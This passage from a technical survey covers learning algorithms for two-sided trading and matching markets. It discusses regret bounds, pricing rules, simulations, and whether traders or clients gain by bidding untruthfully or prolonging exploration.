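| Buyer 3 | 0.4 | 400 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Seller 1 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Seller 2 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
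| Seller 3 | 0.8 | 600 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Three pairs trade, because even the third bid is higher than the third ask. The price is (0.70 + 0.55)/2 = 0.625. Buyer 3 loses 0.225 and seller 3 loses 0.175, so the total gain from trade is 0.5 instead of 0.9. Buyers 1 and 2 each pay 0.025 too much, which goes to sellers 1 and 2.

Buyer 3 and seller 3 lost money but gained data. Once each has traded about 1,000 times, their bonuses are 0.19. Buyer 3 then bids 0.59 and seller 3 asks 0.61, so they stop trading, except in occasional later rounds when the logarithm in their bonuses has grown.

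### Total regret and individual regret

Basu and Sankararaman prove that social-welfare regret is at most of order MN ln T/Δ, where Δ is now the smallest distance between any trader's valuation and the correct price. Individual regret is also logarithmic for traders who shouldn't trade, of order √M·ln T/Δ for a buyer and √N·ln T/Δ for a seller.

Traders who should trade have regret of order √(T ln T), plus a logarithmic term, because the price is never exactly right. The pricing error shrinks like 1/√t, so it adds up to about √T over T rounds. Pricing errors don't affect social welfare, since what a buyer overpays goes to a seller. With α = 4, the leading term is 4√(T ln T), or about 15,000 after a million rounds, compared with the 100,000 that Buyer 2 would earn at the correct price.

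VCG prices have regret of order T^(2/3). The average price is easier to learn because it depends on the last buyer and the last seller who should trade, and both trade in nearly every round.

Lower bounds show that these rates are close to optimal. Even if the price is fixed and known and there are plenty of goods, a buyer faces a two-armed bandit problem because she must choose between buying and staying out. If her valuation is very close to the price, she can't tell which is better, and her regret is at least √T/36 on some problem. Social regret grows at least logarithmically in T, even if a central planner sees all the results.

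Basu and Sankararaman also simulated a market with eight buyers and eight sellers, of whom five on each side should trade. Over 50,000 rounds, the number of trades settled at five, the price approached the correct one, and social regret grew roughly like ln T. In additional simulations in the 2022 version, having more sellers who shouldn't trade increased social regret but hardly affected the regular traders. The simulations didn't include a market with upper bounds on both sides, so they don't show how often trade would stop in a larger market.

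### Whether traders would follow the rule

A newcomer has a selfish reason to bid her upper bound. If she should trade, her profit grows in proportion to T, and if she shouldn't, she loses only on the order of ln T in finding that out.

The incentive is weaker for the traders who set the price. In the example, buyer 2 trades in every round anyway, so she learns just as much if she drops her bonus after round 10,000 and bids her average. This lowers the price by half her bonus and saves her about 6,300 by round one million.

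She can gain much more by bidding below her valuation. If everyone else bids truthfully, a bid just above 0.5 lowers the price from 0.6 to 0.5, so both buyers gain 0.1 per round and both sellers lose 0.1. Basu and Sankararaman find that if traders know their own valuations and care only about the current round, only the last buyer and the last seller who should trade can gain by bidding untruthfully. They don't consider traders who plan ahead, so it is unclear what a trader could gain by manipulating what others learn.

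A better pricing rule can't solve the whole problem. *Online Two-Sided Markets* (2025) cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 proof that no fully efficient mechanism for trade can be truthful, individually rational and free of subsidies. VCG is truthful, but in the example it charges each buyer 0.5 and pays each seller 0.7, so the auctioneer loses 0.4 per round.

Much recent work on learning in trade assumes that new traders, who know their valuations, arrive in every round. This avoids long-term strategy, because a trader who appears only once can't profit from influencing later prices. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2025) makes this assumption, and only the platform learns.

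There has been more progress on incentives in matching markets. Liu, Mania and Jordan prove that if all other clients rank freelancers by upper confidence bounds, a client who deviates can gain at most order ln T in total over what she would get from her best stable partner. Without a platform, clients can gain more. In the algorithm of Liu, Ruan and colleagues, a client can make offers to a freelancer she doesn't want so that a rival avoids the one she does want, and on some problems her gain grows in proportion to T.

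Scheduled exploration has a similar weakness. Suppose a client values three freelancers at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and her best stable partner is the one worth 0.3. During the rotation she gets 0.6 on average, so she gains by prolonging it. If she never signals that she has finished learning, the rotation continues forever and the other clients have linear regret.

Kong and Li (2024), in *Improved Bandits in Many-to-One Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility*, point out this flaw and propose an algorithm in which clients don't wait for everyone else. Each client explores only until she knows her favourite among the freelancers who haven't rejected her, then stays with him until he rejects her for someone he prefers. If the others follow the algorithm, no client can get a better final partner by misreporting her favourite. Regret is still logarithmic in T, but with one job per freelancer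 the bound is N² times larger, leaving aside a more favourable definition of the gap. The theorem covers only the final partner, so a client might still gain by delaying while she is matched with freelancers she prefers to her final partner.
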